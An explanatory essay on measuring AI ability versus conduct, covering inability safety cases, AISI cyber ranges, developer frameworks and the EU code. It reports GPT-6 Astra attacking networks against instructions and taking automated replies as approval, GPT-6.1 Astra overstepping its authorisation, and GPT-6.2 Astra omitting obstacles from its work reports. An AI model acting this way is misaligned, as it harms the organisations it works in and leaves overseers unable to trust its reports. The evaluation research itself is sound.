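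Developers can use this reasoning in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In November 2024 AISI published a template for the part of a safety case that uses an "inability" argument to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. An inability argument must show two main things: that the system would need certain skills to cause the harm, and that it lacks at least one of those skills even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit it.

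The argument covers only harms that require skill. An agent with permission to delete files could erase a company's records by mistake, even if it had failed every hacking test. To rule that out, the company has to check what the agent is allowed to do.

An inability can also be temporary. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight models of proteins whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. It found that filtering was effective and removed little else, but that its effects might not survive further training. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can't cause the harm, whatever its goals, but someone may be able to supply that knowledge later. An inability argument therefore has to cover what people could teach the model as well as what they could persuade it to do.

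More seriously, inability arguments stop working once models become capable enough. Nobody could now use AISI's template to show that GPT-6 Astra lacks offensive cyber skills. Developers of such models have to argue instead that safeguards will prevent misuse, that people will detect and contain misbehaviour, or that the model won't misbehave. In 2025, AISI published an example of a safety case based on safeguards. The argument that the model won't misbehave depends directly on evidence about its conduct, but the others depend on it too, since monitoring that catches occasional misconduct may not cope with an agent that misbehaves in a third of its runs.

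### Why measure what a system does?

A measure of what a system could do is too broad if it allows unlimited retraining. With enough data and computing power, someone could replace everything a large model has learned, so almost any large model could acquire almost any skill that another model of the same design has. A test that allowed this would measure the model's design and the attacker's budget, and would rate a harmless model the same as a dangerous one.

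Evaluators can limit the budget, as OpenAI did when it tried to misuse its gpt-oss models, but they then have to set it using evidence about who might attack and what resources those attackers would have. So even a measure of ability that leaves out what the system wants still depends on what other people want and what means they have.

A second reason to measure conduct is that harm depends on what systems do. Car insurers price policies using accident records rather than the ability to run over a pedestrian, because nearly every licensed driver has that ability. Similarly, if three competing AI agents can all break into a company's network, a customer choosing among them learns more from how often each one exceeds its instructions.

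Conduct tests also reveal differences that have little to do with skill. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The simulation always sent an automated reply telling the model to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval. Its rate of misconduct might be much lower than 29.2 per cent in a company where a person answered "no", but it might not be lower in one that lets agents run overnight with nobody to answer them.

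A driver's record is useful because driving habits change slowly, but Astra's conduct changed sharply with its instructions. Its rate of misconduct fell from 52 to 8 per cent when AISI reworded them, so one figure can't describe its conduct everywhere. Evaluators need to report how the rate varies with the instructions, the difficulty of the task and the chance of being caught. They also need to look for kinds of misconduct that have never occurred before. AISI considers this an unsolved problem, according to Help Net Security.

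The philosophical objection to measuring ability is that an AI system may have no stable wants for us to vary. We know what it would mean for Clara to want different opening days, but it's less clear what wanting something different would mean for a system whose aims seem to come from its latest instructions. Even in the September tests, Astra may not have wanted to attack anyone. It gave different justifications for its attacks, including that they would do no harm and that it had no other way to finish the task.

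This objection is weaker than it looks. On Harding and Sharadin's account, evaluators only need to direct the system's output at a different end and see whether it succeeds, without first finding out what it wants. A lack of stable wants is at least as much of a problem for measuring conduct. If a system had no lasting inclinations, its good behaviour on Monday would be weak evidence of how it would behave on Tuesday, though its skills would probably be the same on both days.

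### From a test score to power over an outcome

A score on an ability test is evidence of a system's general ability, but its power over outcomes also depends on access, permissions and how other people respond. In Morriss's terms, that power depends on ableness. Both sides sometimes mistake such a score for a measure of how much the system could bring about in the world.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, shows how far what a system could do can differ from what it does. The range, which AISI reported on in December 2026, imitates a well-protected company network and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra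 and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Succeeding 12 times in a row is strong evidence of skill. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a mistake in setting up the range let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The range had automated protection but no security team. Help Net Security notes that, unlike most companies' networks, it had no cloud services and no real users.

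If a test network has no security team, the test can't fully measure what Astra could do to a real company, whose staff would respond once they noticed an intruder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar conclusion. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, so power in deployment can also be higher than a test score suggests.

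We can separate these influences by writing the chance that a task leads to a successful attack as

P(harm) = P(access) × P(attempt) × P(break-in) × P(nobody stops it),

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose an agent has access to a vulnerable network in one task in ten, attempts an attack in one in a thousand of those, always breaks in when it tries, and escapes the security team one time in ten. The chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000 tasks. If a criminal controlled the agent and told it to attack whenever it could, the chance would rise to one in 100.

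A range such as Zero Energy measures only the chance of a break-in, and AISI's September test mainly measured the chance of an attempt. Neither measures access or a security team's response, both of which a company can change without altering the model. For example, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The cutoff reduced what the systems could do to outsiders, even if it left their skills and inclinations unchanged.

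AISI plans to test future models on Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Mathur explains that this should help distinguish what a model can do to gain access from what it can do afterwards. Adding a security team that responds would make the test an even better measure of power, but only of power over companies with a similar team.

### What frameworks and rules require

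Most developers of leading models have published frameworks that link test results to safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on ability, with "High" and "Critical" thresholds for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one chapter on these abilities and another on alignment, which covers conduct such as obeying restrictions and not deceiving users.

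Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, uses ability to judge even the risk that a model might undermine human control. A model crosses the threshold if it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation to do so, whether or not it shows any sign of trying. This is another inability argument, and it should work until a model crosses the threshold. After that, DeepMind would need monitoring or evidence about the model's conduct.

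Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models, lists capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals) and "affordances" (such as access to tools) as separate sources of risk that evaluations may need to assess. However, companies must define the levels of risk they will accept in terms of capabilities, and can choose whether to include propensities as well. The code also requires evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the people who might realistically misuse the model.

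Both the developers' frameworks and the EU code base their formal limits on ability. This is understandable, since ability is easier to compare across tests and less likely to change suddenly. But this approach fits badly with the most important release decision of 2026.

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. These faults concern what the model does, and the explanation didn't mention any ability threshold. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it rated the model's abilities as more dangerous than those of any model it had released before. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and was the company's first released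 model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised behaviour by the model.

In practice, OpenAI used ability to decide how strong the safeguards should be and conduct to decide whether to release the model. That division seems sensible, but it left outsiders with little to check, because OpenAI named and defined the ability thresholds but said only that the model's conduct should be as good as the company wanted. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Poor reporting to users was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it would help to know how much worse that model was. If a company published a limit, such as a maximum rate of exceeding permissions on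 a named set of tasks, others could judge whether it had applied the same standard twice.

### Different decisions need different quantities

People who disagree about what evaluations should measure often have different decisions in mind. A developer about to publish a model's parameters can't rely on the model's usual behavior, because others can retrain it. If the decision is whether to let an agent run a payroll system, there is less reason to worry about someone stealing the model and more reason to worry about the agent taking shortcuts.

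| Decision | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to publish a model's parameters, or how well to guard them | Ability after retraining, at the budgets of likely attackers | Whoever gets the parameters can change the model's conduct |
| Whether to open a hosted model to the public | Ability, and how much work it takes to get past the refusals and filters | Users choose the requests but can't retrain the model |
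| Whether to let an agent work unsupervised | Conduct under the instructions and pressures of that job | Harm is possible even if nobody wants it |
| Which permissions to give the agent | The worst it could do with them | The company can limit the damage in advance if its view of the agent's conduct is wrong |

A company that uses agents usually faces the last two decisions together, so it needs both measures. Suppose it is choosing between two agents for payroll. The first exceeds its instructions in 1 per cent of runs but can do little more than fill in forms. The second does so in 0.1 per cent of runs but could break into the rest of the company's network. Suppose also that a misfilled form costs $100, a break-in costs $10 million, and each act of misconduct causes the worst harm the agent can do. The first agent's misconduct then costs an average of $1 per run and the second's $10,000.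 Tighter permissions might reduce the second agent's average cost far more than another round of training would.

Measuring both also helps explain changes over time. If a new version of a model causes more harm than the old one, it may have become more skilled, less restrained or both. Astra's higher rate of completed attacks in AISI's simulations could in principle reflect any of these. Its developer would need to know which to decide whether to restrict the model or retrain it.

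### How easily can someone change what the system is inclined to do?

Most of the remaining disagreement depends on how stable a system's inclinations are, who can change them, and how much effort or money that takes. Evaluators can investigate these factual questions.

To see why they matter, let p be the rate at which a system attempts a harmful act on its own initiative, and r the share of its use that is under the control of someone who has made it attempt such acts. The overall rate of attempts is

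r + (1 − r)p.

Suppose p is one in a thousand. If r is one in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of attempts come from people misusing the system, so the developer should concentrate on the system's own conduct. If r is one in 100, people misusing the system account for about 91 per cent of attempts. Improving the system's conduct would then do little good, and the developer would more urgently need to find out what the system could do when misused. This calculation counts all attempts equally, although a criminal would probably choose more valuable targets than an agent that misbehaves while trying to finish its work.

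Stability affects how far evaluators can trust their estimate of p. The evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging, because Astra's conduct changed a lot with the wording of its instructions and differed greatly between OpenAI's test and AISI's. Evaluators could measure stability by repeating conduct tests after small changes to the prompt, after weeks of use and after harmless retraining. If the results barely changed, evidence of good conduct would deserve more weight than it gets now.

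Who can alter a system's inclinations depends mostly on who holds the parameters. The developer can always retrain its own model. Users of a hosted model can only try prompts, and the developer can watch for jailbreaks and block them. Someone who steals the parameters can retrain the model without the developer's monitoring, so evidence about how the model behaves is only as reliable as the security around its parameters.

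The effort needed to get a well-behaved model to carry out attacks is the easiest of the three to measure. AISI already records how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards, and researchers can record how many examples and how much computing it takes to retrain a model. The more effort is needed, the better we can predict from the model's good behaviour what criminals are likely to do with it.

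It could soon become much easier to change the conduct of models with the kind of ability that Zero Energy tests. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open-weight models may have comparable cyber abilities in 2027. People could then change such a model's conduct without stealing it or getting past a company's filters. The developer's tests of conduct would no longer describe the modified copies, but its tests of ability would still apply to them.
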